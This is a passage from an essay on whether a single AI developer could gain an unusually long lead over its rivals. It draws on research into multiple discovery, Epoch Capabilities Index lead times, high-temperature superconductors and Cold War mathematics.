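Ten years is far longer than the eight months that rivals took in contested AI domains, probably because most of those rivals could read about the leader's method or at least knew that the result was possible. Better evidence of simultaneous discovery comes from teams that started work before they could read each other's results, as in two-player poker, weather forecasting and the 3-SAT proofs of October 2026.

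The number of people working on a problem also matters. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that as this number falls, the problem's solution "may become anything but inevitable". That supports Christiano's view of crowded fields, but it also means a neglected method can go undiscovered for a long time in an otherwise busy field.

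### A leap from a neglected corner

Selection affects how often one should expect a large leap, but the leaps still happened. In 2020 DeepMind was far ahead of every other group in protein structure prediction, so one team can pull that far ahead on a problem many people want to solve.

An unusually long lead could also occur in general AI, even if the field stayed as competitive as it is now, because developers keep producing new models. If future leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index follow an exponential distribution with the recent median of seven weeks, the longest of the next 50 would last about 45 weeks on average. The gap could still be small, since a model can hold first place by a point or two.

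A larger gap might come from an approach few people are working on, as Yudkowsky argued. Clancy's evidence gives this some support. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to have no second discoverer, because few people look for them. Potter found many ties even though the list of inventions included some of this kind, such as electrical induction. Potter considered this weak evidence because the study did not count such inventions separately.

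High-temperature superconductors show how quickly a neglected area can become crowded after a discovery. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. Most researchers were studying metals. In 1986 two researchers found that a ceramic, an unlikely material, became a superconductor at around that limit. Once the discovery was public, others quickly tried similar ceramics. Within a year they had made the largest jump, with a ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

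If the discoverers keep the method secret, rivals may take much longer. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians were partly cut off from each other, and their research diverged. Clancy retells the story of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved around 1990, Diaconis learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.
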